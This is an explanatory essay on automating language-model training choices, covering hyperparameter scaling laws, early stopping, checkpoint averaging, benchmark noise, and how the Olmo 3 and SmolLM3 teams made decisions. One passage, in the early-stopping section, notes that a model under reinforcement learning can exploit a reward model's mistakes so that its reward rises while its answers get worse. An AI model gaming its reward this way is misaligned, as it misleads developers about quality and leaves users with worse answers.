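For a model with a billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, Step Law gives a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch size of about 1.1 million tokens. DeepSeek's formulas give about 0.0008 and 1.8 million, using the common estimate that training takes 6 operations per weight per token. Li, Zheng and colleagues left this model size out of the data they used to fit Step Law, then trained 120 models of that size to find the best settings. Step Law's settings came within 0.09% of the lowest loss, and DeepSeek's within 0.93%.

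Even halving the learning rate thus raised loss by less than 1%. Li, Zheng and colleagues found that moderate deviations from the best settings make little difference. Their formulas also held for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, and for training data that was 57% code.

The comparison is probably a little unfair to the older formulas. Learning rates usually fall during training. Li, Zheng and colleagues let theirs fall to a fixed, very low value, whereas most earlier work stopped at a tenth of the peak. They show that this change alone raises the best peak rate, so a formula fitted under the older convention would give too low a rate in their test.

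Published formulas disagree on whether the learning rate should rise or fall as the training data grows. Step Law raises it, while a Microsoft formula in Li, Zheng and colleagues' comparison lowers it. A likely explanation is that Step Law also increases the batch size. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) shows mathematically that the best learning rate can rise with the number of tokens if the batch size grows according to certain rules. A developer who used Step Law's learning rate but kept the old batch size might move the rate in the wrong direction.

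### Where transfer holds and where it fails

Yang, Hu and colleagues worked out their theory for width, but larger models usually have more layers as well. In small tests they found that most settings also transferred across depth. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, found otherwise when they varied the depth from 2 to 128 layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and with more layers the additions pile up. Their solution, CompleteP, divides every addition by the number of layers:

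h(next) = h + F(h) / L

Here h is the running total, F(h) is the layer's output and L is the number of layers. An earlier team had recommended dividing by the square root of L and argued that true transfer across depth was impossible. In Dey and colleagues' experiments, only division by L kept the best learning rate the same across depths. For models with about 1.9 billion weights, dividing by L saved 11.8% of the compute at the best shape and 34.4% in a very deep model with 179 layers. They also found that longer training with well-tuned weight decay made the loss much less sensitive to the learning rate, so a failure of transfer does less harm in a realistic run than in a short test.

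Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The standard software multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. When maximal update parametrisation lowers η for a wide model, it therefore also weakens the decay, by a factor of sixteen in the example above. The alternative is to multiply by 1 − λ, which doesn't depend on the learning rate. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) reports that learning rates transferred well to a billion-weight model only with the second version, and argues that this version is a central reason why transfer works in practice. That would be odd, because Yang, Hu and colleagues had listed weight decay among the settings that their method could not transfer.

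The evidence for mixture-of-experts models has improved quickly. In August 2025, *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) still described extending the rules to them as an open challenge. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) then derived rules that also worked after a change in how the model combines the outputs of its parts. In *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026), the best learning rate was almost the same for a proxy with 5.6 billion weights and a target with 20.7 billion, at each of four training lengths from 40 to 100 billion tokens.

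The best learning rate drifted slightly downwards as training got longer. This is a problem because tuning runs are nearly always much shorter than the full training run. In the GPT-3 experiment they were at most about a twentieth as long. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) corrects for this with a cube-root rule, under which a run eight times as long needs half the learning rate. The rule was tested on a narrow model in runs of 5,000 to 20,000 steps, so using it for a long commercial run is a considerable extrapolation. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) still calls longer training a major challenge for learning rate transfer.

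A new optimiser can also invalidate the rules. Lowering the learning rate in proportion to width is right for Adam because of the size of its steps. Yang, Hu and colleagues calculated that with an optimiser that scales each layer's whole update to the size of its weights, the rate should fall only with the square root of the width. A rate of 0.008 at width 256 would become 0.002 at width 4,096, four times the value for Adam. Newer optimisers such as Muon and Shampoo adjust a whole matrix of weights together, and *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) notes that researchers had worked out few rules for this family.

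Developers who fit their own formulas for Muon's learning rate get different answers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model of that name, describes a formula fitted to test runs with models of about 5 and 10 billion weights. It predicted a best learning rate of 0.00051 for large batches, while a formula from the developers of another model, Laguna, gave 0.00032 after a rough adjustment for a different training schedule. The AliceAI developers also report that their formula depended strongly on which dataset they used to measure the loss, much as the best data mixture depends on which test is used.

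### Lower loss, worse results after fine-tuning

This is arguably the most harmless decision to delegate. The search covers only a handful of numbers with well-understood effects, so it is unlikely to produce anything surprising. Mistakes usually either make little difference, because of the plateau, or are obvious, because training diverges. The search also targets the same loss that pre-training reduces, so it doesn't add another proxy. Loss can even be a better guide than the score people care about. Yang, Hu and colleagues got more reliable translation results by selecting on validation loss than on BLEU.

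The weak point is post-training, when developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. A setting that gives the lowest loss before fine-tuning may not give the best model afterwards. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares copies of a one-billion-weight Olmo model that differ only in weight decay:

| Weight decay | Validation loss after pre-training | Reasoning accuracy after fine-tuning |
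|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6088 | Lowest of the three |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | Noticeably higher than with 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | Noticeably higher than with 0.1 |

A sweep on validation loss would have picked 0.1, the worst of the three values for this purpose. The loss with 0.3 is less than 0.5% higher, which many developers would treat as a tie. The loss with 1.0 is 3.7% higher, and most sweeps would have rejected that value.

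Lowering the learning rate towards zero at the end of pre-training reliably reduces the loss, so choosing a schedule by loss would lead to this one. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models whose rate had stayed constant or fallen only to a tenth of its peak often did as well or better after fine-tuning, despite having a higher loss before it. The team also chose the learning rate for fine-tuning by performance on an instruction-following test, because validation loss did not reliably predict that performance either.

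Despite these results, models with a lower loss still tend to do better after fine-tuning, and neither example involves the peak learning rate or batch size, the settings for which the case for delegation is strongest. For weight decay and the schedule, a sensible precaution is to keep several settings with similar losses and fine-tune a small model trained with each before choosing. The extra fine-tuning takes little compute compared with pre-training.

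The argument that automated tuning is harmless also depends on which numbers count as hyperparameters. In the Atari experiments, Jaderberg and colleagues let the software adjust, among other settings, the weight of an additional reward that the program generated for itself during training. Changing that weight changes what the program learns to pursue, whereas changing the learning rate mainly affects how well it learns. The weights in OpenAI's blend of reward signals for ChatGPT are hyperparameters in the same sense, and a search over them would affect how the model treats its users far more than a search over learning rates would.

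## Experiments on stopping training and on choosing and averaging checkpoints

A training run produces a series of checkpoints, and usually only one model goes on to the next stage. Even with the data and hyperparameters fixed, the developer can stop the run early, pick the checkpoint with the best score, or average several checkpoints into a new model. Software can do all of this using only a metric, and it takes almost no compute compared with training.

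### Early stopping

Early stopping means ending a run when validation loss no longer improves. Because the loss wobbles from one check to the next, developers usually add a patience rule. The software stops only after a set number of checks without a new best value, then goes back to the best checkpoint. Here is an invented series of losses, measured after each epoch (one pass through the training examples):

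| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 2.10 | 1.85 | 1.74 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.73 | 1.75 | 1.69 |

With a patience of two, the software continues past the rise at epoch 4 and records a new best loss of 1.71 at epoch 5. The loss is higher at epochs 6 and 7, so the software stops and keeps the checkpoint from epoch 5. With a patience of one, it would have stopped after epoch 4 and kept the checkpoint with a loss of 1.74. With a patience of three, it would have continued to epoch 8 and reached a loss of 1.69.

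The rule guards against overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new text. Pre-training seldom needs it. The model sees most of its text only once or a few times, so it has little chance to memorise, and validation loss normally keeps falling until the compute budget runs out. The learning-rate schedule also usually assumes a planned training length.

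Fine-tuning datasets are small, and developers train on them repeatedly. OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, for 16 epochs on about 13,000 prompts with example answers, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

Reward models overfit easily too. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) held back 1% of its data for validation and found that validation loss levelled off after about two epochs when training only a small set of added weights. When training all the weights, which overfits more, it stopped after one epoch. OpenAI's reward model overfitted within a single epoch when the pairs of responses it learned from were shuffled. People had ranked up to nine responses to each prompt. Nine responses make 36 pairs, with each response in eight of them, so the model was trained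 on the same response up to eight times per epoch. OpenAI solved this by processing all the pairs for a prompt together.

In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new responses, so memorising a fixed set of answers is less of a problem, but it may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Its reward can then keep rising while its responses get worse, and a patience rule based on the reward would never stop the run. Developers need a separate measure to decide when to stop, or a limit on how far the model can move from its starting point. OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the reward when InstructGPT's word choices drifted too far from those of the fine-tuned model it started from.

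### Why averaging weights can help

Averaging the weights of neural networks can work when they are checkpoints from one run or models fine-tuned from the same starting point. Such networks tend to lie in the same "valley" of the loss, and there is often a better point somewhere between them. Averaging fails for networks with little shared training.

Suppose a model has a single weight x and its loss is x², so the best value is 0. Two checkpoints at 2 and −1 have losses of 4 and 1. Their average is at 0.5, where the loss is only 0.25. If the checkpoints are at 2 and 1 instead, the average is at 1.5 and the loss is 2.25, which is worse than simply keeping the better one. In both cases

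average of the losses − loss of the averaged model = variance of the checkpoints' positions

The variance is never negative, so in a bowl-shaped valley the averaged model is at least as good as the checkpoints are on average. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, derive a many-weight version of this condition and use it to explain why merging works. But a developer wants the averaged model to beat the best checkpoint, which requires checkpoints on different sides of the valley. This is plausible when the learning rate is high and the weights keep moving from side to side. Once the learning rate has fallen close to zero, the checkpoints are so close together that averaging them changes little.

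The best-known early form of checkpoint averaging for neural networks is stochastic weight averaging, which Izmailov and colleagues introduced in 2018 and which averages checkpoints from a single training run. A common variant is the exponential moving average, in which each new checkpoint gets a fixed share of the average and the shares of older ones gradually shrink.

### The greedy model soup

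Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged models from separate runs. A hyperparameter sweep leaves a developer with dozens of fine-tuned models, and the usual practice is to keep the best and delete the rest. Their greedy soup reuses the others:

1. Measure every model's accuracy on held-out data and sort the models from best to worst.
2. Start the soup with the best model.
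3. Average the next model's weights with those already in the soup, and measure the accuracy of the result.
4. Keep the new model in the soup if accuracy is at least as high as before. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every model has had its turn.

For example, if the best model scores 80.0% and adding the second gives 80.4%, the second stays. If adding the third then gives 80.1%, the software discards the third, even though 80.1% is better than the best model alone.

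In the main experiment, Wortsman and colleagues used 72 copies of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, which they had fine-tuned with random hyperparameters to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs. Held-out accuracy determined which copies went into the soup, with no human review, and five were kept. The researchers then tested the soup on separate ImageNet photographs and on five sets of images that differ from ImageNet, such as sketches. They also tested ensembles, which need more computation because they run several models on each image and average their outputs.

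| Method | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average accuracy on the five other sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Average of all 72 models | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Ensemble of all 72 models | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |

The greedy soup beat the best single model on both measures without extra training. In a second experiment with a much larger vision model, the greedy soup included 14 of 58 copies and reached 90.94%, compared with 90.72% for the copy with the best held-out accuracy. The previous record was 90.88%. Gains on text classification were smaller, between 0 and 0.8 points.

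The table also shows that, for both soups and ensembles, choosing members by ImageNet accuracy raised accuracy on ImageNet but lowered it on the other image sets, compared with using all 72 models. Some of the rejected models must have been useful on unfamiliar images, which the software could not detect from the held-out photographs. Ensembles improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, but soups did not.

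This loop is quite safe for an automated one. Each round builds on the last without human review, but the software can only average existing models, and the loop ends after one pass through the list. Starting with the best single model also guarantees that the soup does no worse than that model on the held-out data.

### Merging checkpoints during pre-training

Li, Ma and colleagues at ByteDance tested merging checkpoints on mixture-of-experts models with up to 200 billion total weights. They usually averaged ten checkpoints from the long phase of training in which the learning rate is constant. On HumanEval, a programming test, the score of a model with 13 billion weights rose from 31.1 to 36.6, and that of a model with 100 billion rose from 54.3 to 61.6. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the smaller model's gain of 5.5 points means it solved about nine more. Scores on other benchmarks improved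 too, though larger models gained less on some of them.

Early in training, averaging checkpoints that were too far apart made the model worse because the oldest ones were still poor. The best spacing grew with model size, from about 4 billion tokens for the smallest model to about 80 billion tokens for one with 100 billion weights. Once training was complete, averaging 15 checkpoints gave a score nearly one point higher than averaging three.

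The team also used merging to rescue a failed run. It trained a small model with a learning rate so high that the loss shot up and did not recover. Restarting from the average of three checkpoints saved before the collapse let the run continue past the point where it had failed. Starting fine-tuning from a merged model sometimes improved the final result and did not make it worse.

### Merging in place of learning-rate decay

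Developers normally lower the learning rate at the end of pre-training, and they have to decide when to start, how far to lower it and how quickly. They could skip these decisions if keeping the rate constant and merging checkpoints produced a good enough model. Li, Ma and colleagues tested this by splitting a run in two after 1.4 trillion tokens. They lowered the learning rate over 250 billion more tokens in one branch, and kept it constant and merged checkpoints in the other. The merged models performed much better than the models from the first branch early on, and about the same by the end.

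Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, explain why the two methods are so similar. Suppose a run starts at weights W and makes three updates, a, b and c, saving a checkpoint at the start and after each one. All but the first checkpoint include update a, two include b, and only the last includes c. The average of the four is therefore

W + ¾a + ½b + ¼c

Averaging four consecutive checkpoints equally gives the weights the run would have reached if it had made the same three updates at three-quarters, half and a quarter of their size, as with a steadily falling learning rate. Other weightings of the checkpoints imitate other schedules. The equivalence is only approximate, because a run with a falling rate would reach different weights along the way and so calculate different updates.

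Tian and colleagues at Ant Group tested merging checkpoints as an alternative to lowering the learning rate, using a model with 16.3 billion weights. After training it on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, they trained two branches on 400 billion tokens of higher-quality text. The merged branch averaged 64.0 on their benchmarks, compared with 62.7 for the branch with a falling learning rate. After fine-tuning, the merged model still led by 64.1 to 62.9, although it was slightly worse at code. Combining the two methods brought no further gain.

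The 1.3-point lead may be slightly too high. The team used the same benchmark scores to choose each method's best checkpoint and to report its result. It also tried merging over several stretches of training, which probably gave the merged branch more chances to score well by luck. In earlier tests without the switch to better text, merging only roughly matched a falling learning rate.

The merged model also had a higher loss (0.697 compared with 0.675), so a developer choosing by loss would have picked the model with the lower benchmark scores. The earlier fine-tuning experiments showed a similar mismatch.

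Merging saved checkpoints lets software build hundreds of candidate models in an afternoon and rank them all on the same benchmarks, where some will score well by luck. By contrast, a developer who lowers the learning rate gets one schedule per run, and trying another takes a lot of compute.

### How noisy the scores are

Luck affects how checkpoints rank more than a ranked list shows. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) examined the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion weights. These checkpoints should be almost equally good, yet their accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, spanned 1.7 points.

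The team, at the Allen Institute for AI, wanted to know which benchmarks are good enough for making decisions. It defined two quantities:

noise = standard deviation of the last few checkpoints' scores ÷ their mean

signal = (highest score − lowest score among different models) ÷ their mean

A benchmark is useful if its signal (how well it separates models) is large compared with its noise (how much its scores vary between checkpoints). HellaSwag has little noise but also little signal, while ARC-Challenge has a lot of both. Heineman and colleagues also trained 20 models that differed only in their random starting weights or in the order of the data. Benchmarks that varied a lot between these runs also varied a lot between neighbouring checkpoints, so a developer can estimate the noise from the checkpoints of a single run, without extra training.

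The study tested how often small experiments identify the better training dataset, using models trained on 25 datasets. For every pair of datasets, it checked whether the one that produced the better model with 150 million weights also produced the better model with a billion. Random guessing would be right half the time. The study then repeated the test with a different metric, the model's loss on the correct answer, measured per byte of text.

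| Benchmark | Right winner, usual score (%) | Right winner, loss on the correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 83.3 | 95.0 |
| HellaSwag (sensible endings) | 74.3 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.3 | 95.7 |
| Social IQA (social situations) | 55.0 | 80.0 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 51.0 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 46.0 | 76.7 |
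| Average score over 30 benchmarks | 77.0 | 83.7 |

On the two maths tests, the usual score was no better than chance for telling which model was better. Models this small get almost every problem wrong, so the differences between their scores are mostly noise. The loss on the correct answer still shows which model is closer to getting it right, but not whether the model would ever write that answer itself.

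These percentages judge the small experiments against the larger models' scores, which are noisy, so even a perfect small experiment would sometimes appear wrong. They also count every pair, including easy ones between a good dataset and a bad one. A developer choosing among the best few candidates will probably be right less often, as happened in the DeMix experiments on maths.

Averaging each model's scores over its last few checkpoints also helped. This measures existing models more accurately and, unlike averaging weights, doesn't create a new one. For even smaller models, with 60 million weights, scored by their loss on correct answers, it raised the share of winners picked correctly on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. Averaging scores also made it easier to predict from half-finished runs which of two models would end up ahead. Successive halving relies on such predictions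 when it drops weak candidates early.

A test with fewer questions was sometimes better. On MMLU, a large exam covering many subjects, the right winner was identified 2.6 percentage points more often using only the 16 subjects with the best signal-to-noise ratio than using the full exam. Bad questions probably cause some of the noise. Ten of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions were also among the 20 with the worst ratio.

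### A higher loss and better answers

Better measurement does not help if the metric is wrong. When OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT, validation loss began to rise after the first epoch. A patience rule would have ended the run within a few epochs. But the reward model's scores and people's ratings of the answers kept improving, so OpenAI kept training and chose the final models by reward-model score.

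Human judgments of the models' answers exposed the mismatch between validation loss and answer quality. Validation loss measures how much probability a model gives to the exact words of one reference answer. A request usually has many good answers, so a model can become worse at predicting the reference wording and better at answering. This likely explains the mismatch, though *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* does not test that explanation.

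The reward model is also only a proxy for human judgment. In a separate check, OpenAI trained reward models on the choices of some of its labellers, the contractors who compared answers, and tested them on the choices of the others. The models predicted the preferred answer 69.6% of the time, close to the rate of about 73% at which labellers agreed with one another. OpenAI preferred the reward model's score to loss because it had found the score more predictive of human judgments, but it did not publish figures for that comparison.

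After that, OpenAI also used the score to pick the checkpoints of two rival models for comparison and to settle a contest between two of the researchers, who had each spent an hour looking for the best introductory text to put before GPT-3's prompts. In reinforcement learning, the score became the training target, which puts much more optimization pressure on it than choosing among a few checkpoints does.

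### Longer pre-training and worse fine-tuning

Benchmark scores can also mislead when the model still has another stage of training ahead. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) studied public checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an older Allen Institute model with about a billion weights. Its benchmark scores kept improving until pre-training ended at 3 trillion tokens, so choosing the checkpoint by those scores would have meant taking the last one.

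The researchers found the problem by fine-tuning earlier checkpoints as well. After fine-tuning on human-preferred conversations, the final checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following than the one from 2.3 trillion tokens, and about 2% lower on several standard benchmarks. It scored about the same as the checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pre-training had brought no benefit for this purpose. When they instead fine-tuned the model to handle images, longer pre-training kept improving its image scores but made it lose more ability on some text benchmarks.

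Springer and colleagues argue that longer pre-training makes a model's weights more sensitive to change. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models, it did more damage the longer the model had trained. Extra pre-training helps at first because the model improves faster than it becomes fragile, but eventually fine-tuning destroys more than the extra training added. Gentler fine-tuning does less damage, but the model may then learn less of the new task.

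The OLMo result may also be due to the learning rate, which fell over the single run that produced the checkpoints. It had fallen less by the earlier checkpoints, which may itself make them easier to fine-tune. To rule this out, the team trained models with 15 to 90 million weights from scratch, lowering the rate to zero in every run, and still found the effect. However, these models are tiny, and the team did not see the effect in OLMo models with 7 billion weights at up to 3 trillion tokens. OLMo-1B had also trained on more than 100 times as much text as is compute-efficient by a common rule of thumb. The result is a good reason to fine-tune a few checkpoints before choosing one, but it is weak evidence that large models have trained for too long.

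The same problem arises between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) compares ways of predicting which fine-tuned models will be best after reinforcement learning. Accuracy on a single attempt was a worse predictor than either loss on held-out examples or the share of problems a model solved at least once in 64 attempts. Loss was the misleading metric for InstructGPT but one of the better ones here, so developers can't use one metric to choose checkpoints at every stage.

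## What developers report about which choices they automated

The experiments so far mostly tested one kind of choice at a time. A team releasing a model has to make all of these choices with limited time and compute, and a few teams have described how they did it. The two fullest accounts are about Olmo 3 and SmolLM3. There are shorter remarks about Llama 3, DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2, a large Chinese model.

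Developers write these accounts afterwards, when they know what worked. Hugging Face criticises published reports for leaving out failures and making every decision look obvious in hindsight. Its own playbook describes more of them, including a restart of SmolLM3's training after a trillion tokens. The finished model was trained on 11 trillion. But Hugging Face still chose which failures to describe. Both models are also small and come from organisations that make a point of publishing their methods, so they are weak evidence about companies that keep their methods secret.

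It is also hard to interpret a report that doesn't mention a human check, because a developer may report only that a checkpoint had the best score even though people spent a week trying the model out. Mentioning a human check doesn't show that it changed anything.

| Model | Choice | Metric | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Pre-training mixture | Predicted loss on correct answers | Used the result of a search within limits they had set |
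| Olmo 3 | Mid-training mixture | Benchmark scores in trial runs | Compared the results and chose the sources |
| Olmo 3 | Base model checkpoint | Benchmark scores | Kept an average of two runs because it scored higher |
| Olmo 3 | Fine-tuned checkpoint | Benchmark scores | Put questions to the candidates before choosing |
| Olmo 3 | Length of reinforcement learning | Benchmark scores, still rising | Stopped because compute ran out |
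| SmolLM3 | Share of code | English benchmarks | Raised the share, then reversed the change |
| SmolLM3 | Attention design | Performance in a test run | Took the design that needed less memory |
| SmolLM3 | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-following tests | Found a fault that the tests had missed |
| Llama 3 | Post-training mixture | A wide range of benchmarks | Adjusted the mixture in every round |
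| DeepSeek LLM | Learning rate and batch size | Loss in smaller runs | Fitted formulas to the runs |

Software calculated only Olmo 3's pre-training mixture and DeepSeek's learning rate and batch size. People made the other decisions after looking at scores, although for the Olmo 3 base model they seem to have simply taken the higher-scoring option.

### Do developers still mix data by hand?

In August 2025, Chen, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that developers "continue to rely on heuristic exploration" for data mixtures, meaning trial and error with handpicked mixtures, because no automated method had proved reliable. They were presenting their own automated method, so they had an interest in saying this, and their examples date from 2024 or earlier. One is Llama 3, whose developers at Meta wrote that they carefully adjusted the mixture in each round of post-training to do well on many benchmarks,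 repeating some high-quality sources and using less of others.

Olmo 3, released a few months later, is a partial counterexample. Ettinger and colleagues used a search to set the mixture for nearly 6 trillion tokens of pre-training, and limited how often any source could repeat to about four to seven times. They tested the recommended shares of web topics on billion-parameter models. Average performance was better than with the natural proportions, but performance on 13 of 54 tasks was worse. The team accepted these losses, which were small.

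People still made important decisions around the search. The team ran the first round on an older collection of web text because the new one wasn't finished, and expected the results to carry over. In a later round, the team fixed the share of code at 25%, but only for that experiment. Code makes up 6.9% of the final mixture.

People also keep changing the list of sources during model development. *Olmix* (2026) works through a sequence of such changes, starting from 24 domains. The developer adds programming languages, then six more sources, revises the PDF collection, drops one source and finally splits the PDFs into smaller groups. Updating the mixture after every change took 216 proxy runs in total when most earlier shares stayed frozen, and 272 when the software recalculated more of them.

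### Trial runs for the later stages

For mid-training, a shorter phase on 100 billion tokens of selected text, the Olmo team dropped the web topic proportions found by automated search. In its tests, they had brought no improvement over the natural proportions, and they made the work more complicated.

Instead, the team compared sources in short training runs. Typically, it trained one model on 5 billion tokens from the candidate source and 5 billion of web text, and compared it with a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. For maths, it considered 25 sources in 80 runs and kept five. It then tested complete mixtures of 100 billion tokens in five rounds, adding promising sources as it went. People saw the results of each round of this loop before they set up the next.

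The team also tried two deliberately lopsided mixtures. These are some of the scores, with an average over all six groups of tests, each counted equally:

| Mixture | Maths | Code | Answering questions in free text | Average of six groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, questions and instructions | 27.5 | 11.9 | 72.5 | 42.7 |
| Maths, code and written reasoning | 60.8 | 35.6 | 65.9 | 55.4 |
| Final mixture | 57.3 | 31.2 | 73.1 | 56.2 |

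Ettinger and colleagues describe the final mixture as a healthy balance, which is a judgment about what the model is for. If maths and code counted twice, the mixture that favours them would score higher, 53.6 to 53.2.

One test shows why it helps to have someone look into a bad score. The team added example conversations to the training text, with special markers for where each turn begins and ends. The model trained on this text scored 0 on GSM8K, the school maths test, while a model trained on the same conversations without the markers scored 49.4. The team found that the first model was putting the markers into its answers, which the scoring program then couldn't read. It kept the conversations and removed the markers. Software that tested only the version with markers would have rejected the conversations too.

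Leaked benchmark questions can also inflate scores. The Olmo team searched its mid-training data for benchmark questions and found many, including complete test sets. Much of the leakage was in two existing collections, Flan and Nvidia's Nemotron data, which the team had included because they improved question answering in short runs. After the team removed the leaked material, scores on some benchmarks dropped substantially. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because the team also removed examples that the benchmarks' makers had intended for training. But any search that ranks sources by benchmark score will tend to favour sources that contain the answers.

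In post-training, the team again relied on trial runs, adding each category of fine-tuning examples to a small base set and checking which test scores improved. Nearly every category helped on at least one test, so the team used at least some of each. Testing every option for reinforcement learning was impractical, so people chose the mixture. They used roughly equal amounts of maths, code, instruction following and chat, with slightly more maths and instruction following because those had seemed most effective. They chose this mixture for the model with 7 billion weights and, for lack of time and compute, reused it for the one with 32 billion.

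Hugging Face also worked by trial and error. According to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a blog post about the playbook, the SmolLM3 team raised the share of code from 10% to 25% and reversed the change when scores on English benchmarks fell sharply.

Chen, Ouyang and colleagues were therefore largely right about the later stages of training, but Olmo 3 shows that at least one developer now automates the search for a pre-training data mixture. The difference is probably due to compute, since a search over mixtures for reinforcement learning would need proxy models large enough to produce long chains of reasoning.

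### Inherited settings

Many hyperparameters and design choices come from another team's model. Hugging Face notes that Alibaba's first Qwen models started from Llama's design, Llama 3 from Llama 2's, and Kimi K2 from DeepSeek-V3's, and that developers inherit training settings in the same way. This saves a great deal of work, but a choice one team made with its own benchmarks can end up in another team's model without a new test.

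The playbook's rule is to test every change. A new design passes if it improves the skills the developer cares about, or if it brings another benefit, such as lower memory use, without reducing performance more than is acceptable. People decide which changes to test and what counts as acceptable. Hugging Face advises against trying every combination of changes, since there are too many and the changes affect one another.

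Most of these tests used a model with a billion weights, trained on 45 billion tokens, according to the *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025). Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* describes a larger test, on a model with 3 billion weights, that compared two designs for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. The designs performed equally well, so the team decided on memory use and chose the one that needed much less.

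The Olmo team's learning rates don't appear to come from a formula. The peak rate was 0.0003 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.0006 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Ettinger and colleagues call the larger model's higher rate unintuitive, but note that its batches were twice as large, which partly offsets the difference. The Step Law formula would have given the larger model about a third of the smaller one's rate.

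### Checkpoints and "vibe tests"

The Olmo team ran mid-training twice for its larger model, with different random seeds, and averaged the two resulting models. The averaged model scored higher than either run on the team's main groups of tests, so they kept it. Early experiments with the smaller model had shown no similar gain, and the team used a single run for that model.

In the next stage, the team trained the larger model to handle texts of up to 65,536 tokens, eight times the previous limit. The model's average maths score fell from 69.7 to 61.4, while its scores on the other groups of tests changed by little more than a point. Choosing the checkpoint with the best average on these tests would have meant rejecting the new model. The team went ahead with it because they valued the ability to read long documents more than the lost points.

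The team put its "vibe-test" questions to the candidates after fine-tuning and again after preference tuning, a stage in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In describing these choices, Ettinger and colleagues don't give the questions or any example of an answer that changed the ranking. For the larger model, the team spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming the fine-tuned checkpoints, so the questioning was probably brief. They mention the merge that produced the final checkpoint after the vibe tests but don't say whether anyone put questions to the merged model, though people may well have done so as part of the confirmation.

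The best evidence that such tests matter comes from SmolLM3. According to the same blog post, the model followed instructions perfectly in automated evaluations, but when the team chatted with it, it ignored its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before a user's messages. A bug had removed the system prompt from every training example. The evaluations probably didn't depend on system prompts, so selecting checkpoints by score wouldn't have revealed the problem. After a few minutes of conversation revealed it, the team could look for the cause in the data instead of choosing another checkpoint.

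### When to stop and what to release

No metric told the Olmo team when to end reinforcement learning. It released its first large reasoning model after 750 training steps, then continued the same run for another 21 days and released the result as Olmo 3.1. It stopped at 2,300 steps because of limited compute, while performance was still improving overall. Some of the scores changed a lot on the way:

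| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After 750 steps | After 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Safety tests | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |
| AlpacaEval (chat, rated by a language model) | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

The chat score fell by almost ten points in total, even though part of the reward came from a language model that rated chat answers. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because repeated runs of AlpacaEval varied by only about 1.2 points on average.

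Ettinger and colleagues mention the latest benchmark drop but present Olmo 3.1 as the better model because it improved in maths, reasoning and instruction following. A rule blocking any release with a clear loss on a main benchmark would have stopped Olmo 3.1, while a rule based on the average score would have allowed it. Someone who mainly wants a model for conversation might reasonably prefer the earlier version.

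## Theory of repeated selection on an imperfect metric

Scores influenced at least five successive choices in building Olmo 3, and most of those choices started from the result of the previous one. The effects of such a series are hard to identify from the finished model, but fairly simple mathematics shows what could go wrong.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is

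M = V + E

where V is the checkpoint's true value and E is a random error. Both are relative to the average checkpoint, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero, so the metric isn't biased for or against any checkpoint.

The winner's score will still be too high on average, because most winners are partly good and partly lucky. The size of the effect follows in a few steps:

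1. V and E are independent, so the standard deviation of the scores is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41.
2. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean.
3. The winner therefore scores about 1.87 × 1.41 = 2.64.
4. V and E have the same spread, so on average each contributes half of that. The winner is really worth 1.32, and the other 1.32 is luck.

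If V and E have different spreads, the winner's expected value is its score times var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)), where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation.

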